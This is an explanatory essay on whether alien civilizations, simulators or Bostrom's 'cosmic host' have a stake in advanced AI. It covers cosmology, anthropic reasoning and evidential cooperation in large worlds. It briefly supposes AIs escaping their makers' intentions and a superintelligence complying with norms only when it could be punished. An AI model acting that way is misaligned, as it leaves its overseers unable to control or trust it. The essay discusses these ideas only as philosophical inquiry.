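# Extraterrestrial civilizations and cosmic norms as stakeholders in the AI transition

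## What it would mean for other civilizations to have a stake in advanced AI

People discussing what advanced AI should achieve usually consider the interests of humans, and sometimes those of animals and AI systems. There is a small literature, mostly philosophy with some cosmology, on whether the interests of civilizations elsewhere in the universe should count too. It focuses on the AI transition, the period in which AI goes from present systems to superintelligence and the world adjusts. A superintelligence is an AI, or a civilization run by AI, that far exceeds humans in nearly every kind of thinking.

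Suppose a superintelligence from Earth spreads through space over the next few billion years, and every human is content with the result. Along the way, its probes dismantle a planet whose inhabitants had just invented farming, and they fill a million galaxies that another civilization would have settled later. That outcome might still count as a failure because of what it did to others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that an exclusive focus on humans and other earthly beings "may be objectionable and unwise". He also thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning the entity or entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence, and that we may have reason to respect its rules.

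People could have asked these questions before computers existed, but AI gives them more practical importance because superintelligence could make expansion into space feasible. Bostrom remarks that human civilization has almost no power beyond the crust of one planet. To settle other galaxies, a civilization would need ships that keep working for millions of years in empty space, slow down on arrival and build a new outpost. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) goes through these requirements and expects such journeys to be particularly difficult for biological humans. Machines that can repair themselves and think for themselves are more plausible travellers.

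The travellers would also carry whatever goals their makers gave them, and those goals may be hard to revise. Past a certain distance, a ship can never come home or even get a message home. So if anything is urgent, it is choosing the goals well, because delaying the launch would lose little. By Ord's figures, we would lose about one part in five billion of the volume we could reach by waiting a year, and about 0.02% of the galaxies by waiting a million years.

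Bostrom argues that we can leave wiser successors to sort out our duties to aliens only if those successors are disposed to care about the matter, and that their disposition may depend on choices people make now.

### Three senses of "stakeholder"

The word "stakeholder" covers at least three relations, which writers on this subject tend to conflate. A stakeholder may have interests that our actions affect, norms whose authority obliges us to follow them, or the power to reward or punish us. A national government has all three relations to its citizens, which is perhaps why the differences are easy to miss. A distant civilization could have one of these relations to us without the others.

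The farmers on the dismantled planet lose everything. They can do nothing in return, and their village customs don't bind anyone from Earth, so if we owe them anything, we owe it because of what happens to them.

A civilization could have died out before the Sun formed, after learning far more about right and wrong than humans have. Neither it nor we could help or harm the other. Yet if there are moral truths to find, and it was better at finding them, we would have reason to defer to its conclusions as far as we could learn or guess them. Bostrom argues similarly that living members of the host would surpass us in nearly every other field of knowledge, so we have little reason to expect humans to be more reliable in ethics. The example assumes that some can be more expert in morality than others, which is contested. Anyone who rejects that assumption needs some other source of authority.

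As an example of power alone, suppose someone runs our universe as a computer simulation and has set a rule that automatically deletes any simulated world whose inhabitants build a large enough computer. The operator no longer cares whether the rule is triggered and has no right to our obedience, but we would still be foolish to ignore the rule if we knew of it.

Evidence for one of these relations is not evidence for the others. If Earth's probes would displace many helpless civilizations, we have a reason to take care with them, but it remains open whether we should obey anyone. If a powerful simulator exists, its rules may still be bad. Bostrom's host, as he describes it, might have all three features, and some of his everyday comparisons also mix them. In one, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who have all asked to keep the window open. You are strong enough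 to shut it, but you may have moral reason not to. That seems right, but the passengers' claim to deference comes largely from having to sleep there, and it would be very weak if they were getting off at the next stop.

### Who the candidates are

The candidates differ in how they connect to us, and the connection does much to settle which kind of stake they could have.

The most familiar sort of civilization is one we could meet. It exists now, or will exist, close enough for its ships or signals to encounter ours. Such a civilization could suffer from our expansion and, if it were strong enough, fight back. It could also benefit from trade with us.

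A later arrival is a civilization that appears after ours and finds some of the space around it already taken. It may have an enormous amount to lose and very little leverage over those who came first. If early settlers occupy a region soon enough, they may prevent a civilization from arising there. Researchers call this preclusion. A precluded civilization is an odd stakeholder because it never exists.

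Civilizations that no ship or signal from Earth will ever reach could still have a stake in advanced AI, even though nothing we do can affect what happens where they are. Bostrom points out that powerful beings might have preferences about places they do not control, for instance about the welfare of the individuals who live there. Whether such preferences give them a stake depends on the theory of well-being. On some theories, a frustrated preference makes its owner worse off even if they never learn of it, while on theories that count only experiences, nothing we do can harm these civilizations.

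Simulators, if they exist, don't fit this classification by distance. A simulator would have physical access to every part of our world and more power over us than any neighbouring civilization could, though Bostrom notes that its purposes might rule out interfering. It is much harder to say what a simulator could lose through our choices, but one possibility is the computing resources used to run the simulation.

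### The affectable universe

Simulators aside, the sorting depends on how far anything from Earth can ever travel. Even ships moving at the speed of light for unlimited time couldn't reach everywhere, because the space between groups of galaxies keeps expanding. Ord proposed the name "affectable universe" for the region that anything leaving Earth now could ever reach.

The calculation is short. Let *a*(*t*) be the scale of space at time *t*, with today's scale set to 1. Cosmologists use a map, called comoving distance, that factors the expansion out, so that distant galaxies stay roughly where they are on it. In a year light crosses one light-year of actual space, but only 1/*a*(*t*) light-years on the map. Its total reach from now on is therefore

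∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*), taken from today to the infinite future.

In the standard cosmological model, cosmic distances will eventually double every 12 billion years. Each later stretch of a light-speed journey therefore covers less distance, measured at today's scale, and the total is finite. If distances doubled at that rate from today onward, the total would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light-years. The universe is currently expanding somewhat faster, so the total is 16.5 billion light-years.

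A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe has a radius of 46.4 billion light-years, so the affectable part is (16.5/46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of its volume. Ships traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would get a tenth as far and reach only a thousandth of the matter.

Ord's distances correspond to different kinds of contact. They all assume travel at the speed of light and concern what each side does from now on.

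| Distance of the civilization today, in billions of light-years | What contact is possible |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.2 | A ship from Earth could get there and return |
| 8.2 to 16.5 | We could reach it, or it could reach us, but no one could make the round trip |
| 16.5 to 33.0 | Neither could reach the other's home, but the two could meet in between |
| Beyond 33.0 | Nothing it does from now on can touch anything we can affect |

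Older civilizations complicate the last row, because a civilization that set out earlier could get further. Light that left its source one billion years after the Big Bang can eventually cover 43.6 billion light-years of the map. Ord calculates that humanity would have to be alone out to 79.4 billion light-years, well beyond what we can now see, for us to be sure that we could never interact with anyone.

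These numbers assume that the density of dark energy, the unknown component that drives the acceleration, stays constant, but recent observations have cast doubt on that assumption. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) reports on a survey of millions of galaxies that suggests the universe is not expanding as theory predicts. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covers the final results of a separate project, the Dark Energy Survey, which also do not quite fit the leading theory.

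How much this matters depends on *w*, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. The standard model sets *w* at –1, but Ord also considers other values. If *w* is between –1 and –1/3, expansion still accelerates and only a finite number of galaxies can ever be reached. If *w* is between –1/3 and 0, light leaving Earth would eventually pass every galaxy, so no civilization in our universe would be permanently out of reach. An expanding civilization would then eventually meet others in every direction, provided that the universe is large enough and the chance of life on any given planet is above zero.

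### What the searches have found

No one has detected an extraterrestrial civilization. Starr wrote in September 2026 that there are still no concrete signs of any alien life, let alone technology (*Astronomers Searched 33 Planetary Systems For Alien Signals. One Caught Their Attention*). Mogensen reported in June 2026 that a search of the interstellar comet 3I/ATLAS for artificial signals also found nothing (*Search for alien technology on interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS comes up empty*).

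The latest news comes from a survey at the Allen Telescope Array in California, which watches the patch of sky directly opposite the Sun for narrow-band radio signals whose frequency drifts as a distant transmitter's would. Gerrard and Sheikh (2026) explain in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* that observers in the right place would see Earth cross the face of the Sun once a year, which would be a natural time to send us a message. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) presents the campaign's first data, from three pilot nights in 2023. On December 1, *Scientists Detect Dozens Of Mysterious Space Signals While Looking For Aliens* (2026), on the website of the local radio station Shenandoah Country Q102, relayed a Daily Mail story that the team had gone through more than 11,000 signal charts and picked out 25 for a second look. The sourcing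 is thin, and even taken at face value, the report describes only candidates for rechecking, with about 12% of the planned area covered.

Silence is weaker evidence against fast-expanding civilizations than it seems, because the faster a civilization expands, the less warning Earth would get before it arrives. By Ord's geometry, a civilization spreading at half the speed of light is already halfway to Earth when the first light from its starting point reaches us.

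### Reasoning about parties nobody has observed

We have little evidence about other civilizations, so estimates of how many exist draw on the fact that we exist. Philosophers disagree about how to use this fact, and their debate centers on two rules.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or ten if it lands tails, each in a sealed, numbered room. You wake up in one of the rooms. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like you they imply. Tails implies ten times as many as heads, so the probability of tails is 10/11.

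Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in some reference class. Someone would wake up whether the coin landed heads or tails, so waking is no evidence either way, and the probability of tails stays at 1/2. If you then see that you are in room 1, your probability of heads rises to 10/11, because you were certain to be in that room under heads but had only a one in ten chance under tails. (An SIA reasoner who sees the same number goes back to 1/2.) To use SSA, you also have to decide who belongs in the reference class. If the experimenter had put chimpanzees in rooms 2 to 10, the answer would depend on whether chimpanzees count.

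Applied to civilizations instead of people, SIA favors a crowded universe, while SSA favors one in which a civilization like ours, at this date and around this kind of star, is typical. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* applies both rules to a model of "grabby" civilizations, which expand fast and visibly change the space they hold. Under SIA, it is almost certain that many of them will appear in the part of the future we can affect, while SSA gives about 85% confidence that none will. More telescope time would not settle this disagreement between the rules.

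A second dispute is about how to act toward civilizations we can never contact. Suppose you and an exact copy of you sit in separate rooms, each with a button that costs the person who presses it one dollar and gives the other person ten. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of your act matter. Pressing the button would lose you a dollar and wouldn't affect your copy's choice, so if you care only about your own money, you don't press it.

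Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence for, including the choices of similar agents elsewhere. Your copy will almost certainly do whatever you do, so you should expect to gain nine dollars if you press and nothing if you don't. On this theory, you should therefore press. Even if the other person isn't an exact copy, you should press whenever doing so raises the probability that they press by more than ten percentage points.

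A causal decision theorist has nothing to gain by cooperating with a civilization 100 billion light-years away. An evidential decision theorist can take the possibility of gains seriously at any distance, because they depend on how closely the aliens' decisions correlate with ours, and no signal has to travel. That correlation is easier to judge for an exact copy of us than for a mind with a different evolutionary history.

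## The cosmic host: whether it exists and how it could have norms

Bostrom introduced the cosmic host as part of a theory of morality in *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), which treats morality as closely related to law and custom. On his account, a society's moral norms are the rules that describe what its members would praise and blame if they corrected their clear factual mistakes. Societies also sit inside larger ones, each with its own norms. A surgeon, for example, belongs to a profession, a country and the human species. Bostrom conjectures that this nesting continues upward, and that at the top there may be norms that come from whoever has the most influence over existence as a whole. He calls that party the cosmic host.

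His 2024 paper keeps the definition nearly word for word. The host is the entity or set of entities whose "preferences and concordats dominate" at the scale of the cosmos. A concordat is an agreement, and the cosmos includes any other universes there may be. Galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences and gods could qualify. Cosmic norms are rules of conduct that members of the host would support and expect others to follow.

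Bostrom thinks that such a host probably exists, but gives no probability. The strength of this claim depends on what "dominate" means. On a weak reading, the host is whoever holds most of the power, so one exists if anyone has influence on a cosmic scale, even if its members are at war or unaware of each other. On a strong reading, the members must agree enough for the host as a whole to have preferences. Most of Bostrom's reasons for believing in a host support only the weak reading, but his later discussion of what the host may want from us requires the strong one.

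### The routes to a host

If we live in a computer simulation, somebody is running it. Bostrom's simulation argument, which he published in 2003, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Suppose advanced civilizations can simulate whole histories like ours, with conscious people inside. Let *f* be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that go on to run such simulations, and *N* the average number of histories that each of those runs. For every original history there are then *fN* simulated ones, so the simulated share is

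*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If only one civilization in 100,000 ever runs simulations, but each one that does runs a million, *fN* is 10 and about 91% of people with experiences like ours live in simulations. Bostrom therefore concludes that at least one of three things is true, though we can't tell which from the argument alone: nearly all civilizations die out before they can run simulations, nearly all the survivors choose not to run them, or we almost certainly live in one.

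It also assumes that a simulated brain would be conscious, and that you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the people with experiences like yours. Another difficulty is that our estimates of what computers can do come from studying this world. If this world is a simulation, they may be poor guides to computers outside it, and Bostrom allows that the simulators' universe may have different physics. This doubt arises only if we do live in a simulation, so it can't be used to deny the conclusion, but it means we can infer very little about who the simulators are.

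A simulator isn't necessarily a cosmic host, either. A graduate student who ran our universe on a university computer would have complete power over us but very little in her own society. She would belong to the host only if her society, or someone above it, were powerful at the largest scale.

A very large universe is a less exotic route to a cosmic host. Bostrom notes that space is infinite if three conditions hold: it does not curve back on itself, matter is spread roughly evenly through it, and it does not wrap around like a video game screen where a ship leaving on the right reappears on the left. In such a universe, anything with a nonzero chance of happening in a given volume happens infinitely often. There would be infinitely many advanced civilizations even if there were only one per trillion observable universes.

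Astronomers have measured the curvature of space and found it close to zero, which fits either an infinite universe or a finite one much larger than the part we can see. We can't observe whether matter beyond the visible region resembles matter here. Still, a large enough finite universe would also suffice for a host to exist, and this seems to be the best supported of the routes to one. But the host would be peculiar, because two civilizations that set out now can meet only if they start less than 33 billion light-years apart, the limit Ord gives. If advanced civilizations are rare, nearly all of them are permanently out of each other's reach. Each might rule its own region, and together they would "dominate" only in the sense that no other civilizations rule anywhere.

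Other universes, if they exist, raise the same problem more acutely. Some theories of cosmic inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion early in our universe's history, predict a vast number of them. String theory appears to allow an enormous number of different forms of empty space, each of which might have a separate universe with its own physical laws. Neither idea has direct observational support. Inhabitants of other universes might have abilities that our physics rules out, but they would have no ordinary way of using them to affect us.

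According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Bostrom concludes that this could make us more confident that a simulator exists without adding to "the expected amount of cosmic host". Suppose a fair quantum coin decides whether a simulator comes into being, and that the simulator would run 1,000 copies of our history. If there is only one world, and we reject the self-indication assumption (SIA), the chance that we live in a simulation is just under 50%. If both outcomes occur, each with a weight of one half, the simulated histories have a total weight of 500 and the original ones a total weight of 1, so the chance is about 99.8%. SIA gives 99.8% even with a single world. But the expected amount of simulation, weighted by branch, is the same whether there is one world or many, so someone who cares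 impartially about everything that exists may have no reason to act differently.

Bostrom also lists SIA among the considerations because it favours a crowded universe, though he acknowledges that it is not a way for a host to exist. SIA favours such a universe before any astronomical observation, which its critics regard as a reason to reject it.

Bostrom's paper discusses gods only briefly, noting that some religions support belief in them and that a powerful deity would satisfy the definition. This is true, but it isn't evidence that a god exists. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), a religious transhumanist's response to the paper, tries to supply some. It argues that we cannot coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. The reasoning resembles the simulation argument. If beings like us tend to become superhuman,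 and we are not the first, others have probably done so before us. But it is a substantial assumption that we are not the first, and someone can hope for a great future because they think humanity is unusual. Even if the inference works, it only supports the existence of older and more powerful creatures, who may be quite unlike the God of most religions.

The last route is that humans build superintelligence and it spreads. Our part of the universe will then contain a host even if it contains none today. This is the only route on which the host's existence depends on human choices, and that makes the host an odd source of guidance. If it were made up solely of our own creations, people who deferred to it would be deferring to preferences that humans had put there, on purpose or by accident.

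### Different routes, different hosts

Bostrom's case is strong in one respect, because any single route to a host would be enough. As an illustration, someone who gives simulators a 20% chance, a sufficiently large universe 50% and a deity 30%, and who treats these as independent, should put the chance of at least one host at 72%. But this person gives no particular host more than 50%, and the hosts have little in common.

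| If the host consists of | Could it act on us? | How united would it be? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators | Yes, anywhere in our world | Unknown: there may be one or many, and they may have simulators of their own |
| Civilizations in a very large universe | Only the nearest, if any | Most pairs can never communicate |
| Inhabitants of other universes | Not by any known physics | No contact, and perhaps no physics in common |
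| A deity or deities | Yes, though it may choose not to | A single supreme God is united by definition, while a pantheon may not be |
| Superintelligences from Earth | Yes, once they exist | That depends on who builds them and how |

Any argument from the host's existence to what it would like depends on which host is meant. Simulators would run the world we live in and might want us to save computing power. That would not matter to a civilization 100 billion light-years away, which would only share the universe with us. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, which describes experiments with AI models on this subject, reports that the same point came up in a debate about the idea between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1: deferring to simulators would require an entirely different normative framework from deferring to aliens.

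### How a host could come to have norms

A norm is a standard that several parties expect one another to meet, and that lasts because they expect it. For example, two fishing nations might keep to a line in the sea because each could make trouble for the other if it strayed. An empire that draws a line for a village it could easily destroy is dominating the village rather than sharing a norm with it. The villagers would be wise to stay behind the line, but it holds only because the empire can impose it with almost no effort.

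Bostrom is aware that his theory may blur the two. In 2022 he asks whether we are close to saying that the weak must suffer what they must, if the powerful have more say in forming norms and moral truth depends on those norms. He answers that norms protecting the weak can arise from struggles among the strong. One faction of an elite, for instance, may need popular support against another and make concessions to get it. This is plausible as history, but it works only where the strong have rivals. A lone simulator or god has none, so any protection it gave us would have to come from kindness. The difference also bears on the separate question of whether its rules would give us moral reasons or merely prudent ones.

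Where a host does have many members, Bostrom suggests several ways they could come to share norms. One is that they end up with similar values. Some philosophers have held that sufficiently enlightened people converge on the same preferences. Societies with AI advisers and the technology to redesign their own minds might also converge, wherever they began. Bostrom adds that, for all we know, AI systems that escape their makers' intentions tend to go wrong in the same direction, so that failures on many planets would produce AIs with the same goal. He also argues that the lack of such convergence among humans so far is not strong evidence against it, since material conditions will change so much. That is fair, but there is still little evidence for or against convergence.

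Even if values converged, that might not unite a cosmic host. Bostrom points out that two superintelligences may have formally identical goals that conflict, as when each wants high reward for itself. Similarity of this kind may give them more to fight about. For values to unite a host, its members must want the same state of the world, such as less suffering anywhere.

Civilizations that meet could form norms as people do, through bargaining, reputation and the threat of retaliation. Distance makes all of these harder. Two civilizations at opposite edges of the Milky Way would wait about 200,000 years for a reply to a message, so many dealings would amount to a single exchange. Each side could also check only what is visible from outside the other's territory. A treaty about borders might hold, but one about how each side treats the minds deep inside its own territory would be much harder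 to enforce, so the resulting norms might cover borders in detail and include very little about welfare.

Bostrom also describes how a host could influence places it does not control. Suppose people on Earth care about suffering wherever it occurs. A distant civilization could relieve a great deal of suffering in its own region, at some sacrifice, and would like us to leave a certain galaxy alone. It uses what it knows of species like ours to predict whether we would, and relieves the suffering only if it predicts that we would. If we can work out that this is its policy, we have a reason to spare the galaxy, even though we have never communicated with that civilization.

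This can fail if the prediction is poor, if we don't know which galaxy the distant civilization cares about, or if it would relieve the suffering anyway. Bostrom also describes a case in which one member of the host wants us to behave well only because a second member will model our behaviour and treat the first accordingly. Such links could connect members with quite different aims, but they require everyone involved to have accurate models of everyone else.

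Control may also come later. A civilization that is out of reach today may meet a stronger neighbour or build a superintelligence that joins the host. On some religious views, God shapes a person's fate more directly after death than during life.

### Cooperation between strangers who never meet

If most members of the host can never communicate, their norms need a basis other than communication. The most developed proposal is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), in which an agent cooperates with distant agents it can never contact, because its own choice is evidence about theirs. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) is the first full treatment of the idea. It builds on Douglas Hofstadter's 1983 suggestion about how similar reasoners should act in a prisoner's dilemma.

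In a dilemma played once, without communication, you and a stranger can each pay $1 to give the other $3. If both pay, each of you gains $2. If neither pays, you both get nothing. If only one pays, that person loses $1 and the other gains $3. Whatever the stranger does, you are $1 better off not paying, so under causal decision theory you should not pay.

An evidential reasoner asks how likely the stranger is to pay in each case. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the stranger pays if you pay, and *p*₀ the probability that the stranger pays if you don't. You expect 3*p*₁ – 1 from paying and 3*p*₀ from not paying, so you should pay only if

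*p*₁ – *p*₀ > 1/3.

Suppose the probabilities are 70% and 20%. Paying is worth 1.1 to you and not paying 0.6, so you pay. If they are 95% and 90%, the stranger is almost sure to be generous, but paying is worth 1.85 and not paying 2.7, so you do better to keep your money. The decision depends on how much your own choice changes your estimate of what the stranger will do.

Information can therefore destroy cooperation. Oesterheld describes a game in which 20 people each send in a postcard, either cooperating, which gives every other player $2, or defecting, which gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. Suppose you are on your way to post a card that says "cooperate" when a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predictions tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Your own choice now gives you almost no new evidence about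 theirs, so you may as well defect. If everyone hears a similar forecast, everyone has the same reason to defect.

This is a problem for a host of superintelligences, since they might be extremely good at predicting each other. Oesterheld proposes acting on the policy you would have chosen before you heard the forecast. The need for ignorance also separates ECL from the deal over the galaxy, which is a form of acausal trade. A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a collection of objections and replies, describes the intuition that traders usually want to verify that their partner is cooperating, while participants in ECL don't want to.

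Our choices surely tell us very little about any one alien's choices, but Oesterheld replies that there are a great many aliens. Suppose 99.99% of agents do not correlate with us at all, but a billion do, and our cooperating makes each of those 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate. If we cooperate, we should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate.

Large numbers also increase what you lose by cooperating. Your choice is also evidence about what distant agents who share your values will do, and if they cooperate, they too give up something you want. Finnveden works out the implications in *Asymmetric ECL* with an example. Alice cares only about paperclips and can make a paperclip for $6 or a staple for $1. Bob cares only about staples and can make either for $6. Alice can therefore make six staples instead of one paperclip, while Bob can make one paperclip instead of one staple.

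Suppose first that there are only Alice and Bob, and that each one's cooperation raises the chance of the other's by 10 percentage points. Bob can choose how much to contribute. A deal that suits both then exists only if the product of the two influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios exceeds 1. Here the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low.

Now let the universe hold very many agents like Alice and very many like Bob. Each agent's choice shifts the probability for those who share its values by 20 points, and for those on the other side by 10. Write *c*AB for an Alice's influence on each Bob, *c*AA for her influence on each other Alice, and so on. Let *g*A be what one Bob's cooperation gains for the paperclip side, and *l*A what one Alice's cooperation costs it. With *n*A Alices and *n*B Bobs, the deal is good for Alice if

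*n*B × *c*AB × *g*A > *n*A × *c*AA × *l*A.

Bob's condition is the mirror image. When we multiply the two together, the numbers of agents cancel, and some deal can satisfy both sides if

(*c*AB × *c*BA) / (*c*AA × *c*BB) × (*g*A × *g*B) / (*l*A × *l*B) > 1.

With the figures above this comes to 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, so a deal is possible. Weak influence on agents with different values doesn't rule out a deal by itself, because what matters is how it compares with your influence on agents who share your values. In the dilemma where each side gives up 1 to give the other 3, with equal numbers on both sides, the one-third threshold now applies to this ratio, so your influence on agents with different values must be more than a third of your influence on those who share yours.

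DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which we should plausibly expect agents to correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't, which would make this ratio low. If the ratio were one tenth on each side, cooperation would be worthwhile only where the benefits were on average more than ten times the sacrifices. Finnveden expects the ratios to be below 1 in most cases. Oesterheld's defence is that an agent with almost any values could use the same decision theory. That shows that agents with different values can correlate, but not that they correlate nearly as strongly as agents who share values, and whether cooperation is worthwhile depends on how large that difference is.

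ECL also depends on a minority view in decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a small sum in an open box, and a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take just the closed one. Causal theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already inside, while evidential theorists take only the closed one. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% chose both boxes and 20% chose one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper and much of the later work, but ECL is not among its current research priorities, according to its *Overview* of the subject.

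If ECL works, something like a cosmic norm might follow. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where hardly any is left. It could reduce suffering by one more unit, or create 100 units of what art lovers elsewhere value. Somewhere else, an art lover has plenty of art and is surrounded by misery that it could easily relieve. Both do better if each serves the other's values. Oesterheld argues that cooperators gain the most from such exchanges if they all pursue the same weighted combination of everyone's goals. They would then share a rule that nobody had issued, and each would follow it for its own reasons.

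Finding the same weights is harder without communication. Oesterheld gives the example of three players with different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and different tastes, who must send each other slices without communicating. Infinitely many ways of dividing the cakes would make all three better off, and even players who reason alike may not settle on the same one. Coordination would be harder still for aliens who knew little about each other's goals.

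Agreement among some can also harm others. In one of Finnveden's examples, two players each have a button that costs its owner $1 and a third player $1, and gives the other button-holder $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. They could afford to compensate the third player, but they do better if they don't. Members of a host might likewise cooperate perfectly among themselves and still have norms that are terrible for everyone else. One commenter on *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on cooperation at a distance, writes that the more powerful a being is, the less interest it has in cooperating at all. Strong beings may hold back if they are unsure where they rank, but this gives the weak little protection.

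### What has to be true for there to be cosmic norms

A host needs only one of its routes to work. For there to be cosmic norms that could guide us, six assumptions have to hold, each of which depends on the ones before it:

1. Minds elsewhere are rational in a sense that lets us reason about them.
2. Some civilizations of such minds exist and reach advanced technology.
3. Some of those can coordinate on a large scale, with or without contact.
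4. They have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos.
5. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or it would be prudent to respect them.
6. A superintelligence could discover what those preferences are.

Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at only 26% for all six.

Doubts begin with the most basic assumption, that the host's members are rational. Bostrom never states this outright, but most of his mechanisms need the members to have preferences, model one another and choose accordingly. Much of the intelligence on Earth does not work this way. Animals often do well with simple habits that suit their surroundings but would fail elsewhere. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend toward human-like intelligence. Octopuses, for example, have dexterous arms but no technology. Even among agents that do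 plan, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found only modest tendencies toward common sub-goals when he modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences.

The relevant minds do seem to be a selected group, since a civilization must be good at planning to rearrange galaxies. But ECL also requires its participants to treat their own choices as evidence about strangers' choices and to act on that evidence. If most human specialists in decision theory resist this, it is hard to be confident that other species or their machines would accept it.

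The fourth assumption is also shaky, because many advanced civilizations might take no part in a host. Some might hide for fear of being attacked if they reveal their position. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković have proposed that civilizations could shut down most of their activity for billions of years, until the universe is colder and each unit of energy can power more computation. Others might merge into their surroundings, as Stanisław Lem imagined in the 1960s, or not care what happens far away. Oesterheld says his kind of cooperation requires agents to care about distant places, since we cannot benefit agents who are indifferent to our part of the universe.

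A common reply is that it takes only one ambitious civilization, or one breakaway faction of a quiet one, to spread across a large region. This may well be true. But if the host is by definition whoever dominates, and the modest civilizations stay at home, then the host consists of those that wanted to expand. Its norms might be poor evidence of what most advanced minds think. Dormant civilizations that woke up with large reserves might also reject whatever the others had agreed in the meantime.

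Bostrom says the host could range from members in open conflict, through members with unrelated aims, to a single united will. He argues that even enemies might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish that someone strong enough would step in and stop the fighting. On Earth, a third country can send mediators or troops, but nobody can send anything between regions that will never exchange a signal, even if both sides want an arbitrator.

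We can still ask which norms very different minds could share. One candidate for a minimal set has five parts: keeping one's beliefs accurate, giving some moral weight to every being that can be harmed or benefited, putting the prevention of extreme suffering first, cooperating with others to the extent that one's choices are linked to theirs, and avoiding irreversible steps. Some of these are more likely to be universal than others. Accurate beliefs and caution about permanent mistakes are useful for almost any goal, so they might be widespread, although a civilization racing for territory could have good reason to take irreversible steps. The norm about cooperation restates ECL and is only as secure as ECL is. The other two are substantive moral views. Humans disagree about whether suffering should take priority over everything else, and a mind that cannot suffer might find the question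 uninteresting. If we keep only the norms that follow from nearly any goal, we have advice on pursuing goals competently but no guidance on whether to leave a galaxy for another civilization.

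## Whether cosmic norms would give us reasons to comply

Even if the cosmic host exists and has norms, such as a rule that young civilizations must leave certain galaxies alone, that alone would not show that humans, or an AI they build, should follow them. Bostrom offers one reason of self-interest and three possible moral grounds, which he calls constitutive, derivative and epistemic. His paper is an outline in bullet points, so turning these reasons into full arguments takes some reconstruction.

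### Self-interest

The prudential argument is the simplest:

1. How things go for us, or for whatever we care about, may depend on whether we keep to cosmic norms.
2. We have reason to make those things go better.
3. So we have reason to keep to cosmic norms, as far as the dependence is real and worth the cost.

The dependence can be indirect. Bostrom compares us to a worker whose junior manager answers to a senior one. The senior manager never deals with the worker, but her wishes affect how the junior manager will respond, so the worker has reason to learn her wishes.

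This argument applies even if the norms are bad, since a shopkeeper has the same kind of reason to pay a protection racket. The reason can also disappear as we learn more. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for acting morally hold only while people are unsure of their own position. Someone who doesn't know whether she will turn out strong or weak has a prudential reason to support a rule that protects the weak, but she loses it once she learns that she is strong. A superintelligence might likewise work out that nobody could ever punish or reward it, and it would then comply only if it had moral motives.

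### Norms as part of morality

The constitutive ground extends Bostrom's theory of morality to the cosmos. In that theory, a society's morality consists of its patterns of praise and blame, with clear factual mistakes corrected.

1. What is right for the members of a society depends on its norms, idealized slightly in this way.
2. We belong to a cosmic society as well as to human ones, and its norms are the host's.
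3. So what is right for us depends partly on the host's norms.

The second premise is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's account of separate communities. He imagines one community whose norm is that everybody ought to favour only blue people, and another with the same norm about green people. If they have little to do with each other, each can treat its own norm as true and the other's "ought" as a foreign concept, of interest mainly to anthropologists. If they interact a lot, it makes more sense to say that they disagree, and that a view is correct if it would prevail after slight idealization. A civilization we can never contact is about as separate from us as a community can be, so its norms would seem to concern a foreign "ought".

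One could reply that the host's society contains ours, as a country contains a profession, but it is unclear what would connect us to the host in the same way. Doctors belong to a country because they live under its courts and deal with its citizens every day. Bostrom also suggests that local norms can depend on higher ones, because someone accused of breaking a local rule can reply that the rule conflicts with a higher one. He concedes that this defense probably fails if the accusers would have to change their views very much to accept it. An appeal to the customs of a galaxy nobody has observed would therefore be unlikely to succeed.

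### Passengers, guests and immigrants

For the derivative ground, the host's norms need not be part of morality. It is enough that we owe the host some consideration:

1. We sometimes owe deference to other people's wishes or rules, even when we think them mistaken and could get away with ignoring them.
2. Our relation to the host is relevantly like our relation to those people.
3. So we owe the host some deference.

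Bostrom supports the first premise with three cases: the train passengers who want the window open, a household whose rules strike a guest as odd, and a country where a new immigrant thinks some laws are mildly harmful and could break them undetected. The premise is plausible in all three. Whether it extends to the host depends on what makes it plausible in these cases. The obvious candidates are consent, benefits and a shared place.

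| Relation | Consent | Benefits received | Shared place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger and fellow passengers | Partial: you bought a ticket for a shared compartment | Few | One small room |
| Guest and householder | Yes: you accepted an invitation and can leave | Food and a bed | The householder's home |
| Immigrant and new country | Usually: you chose to come | Security and public services | The country's territory |
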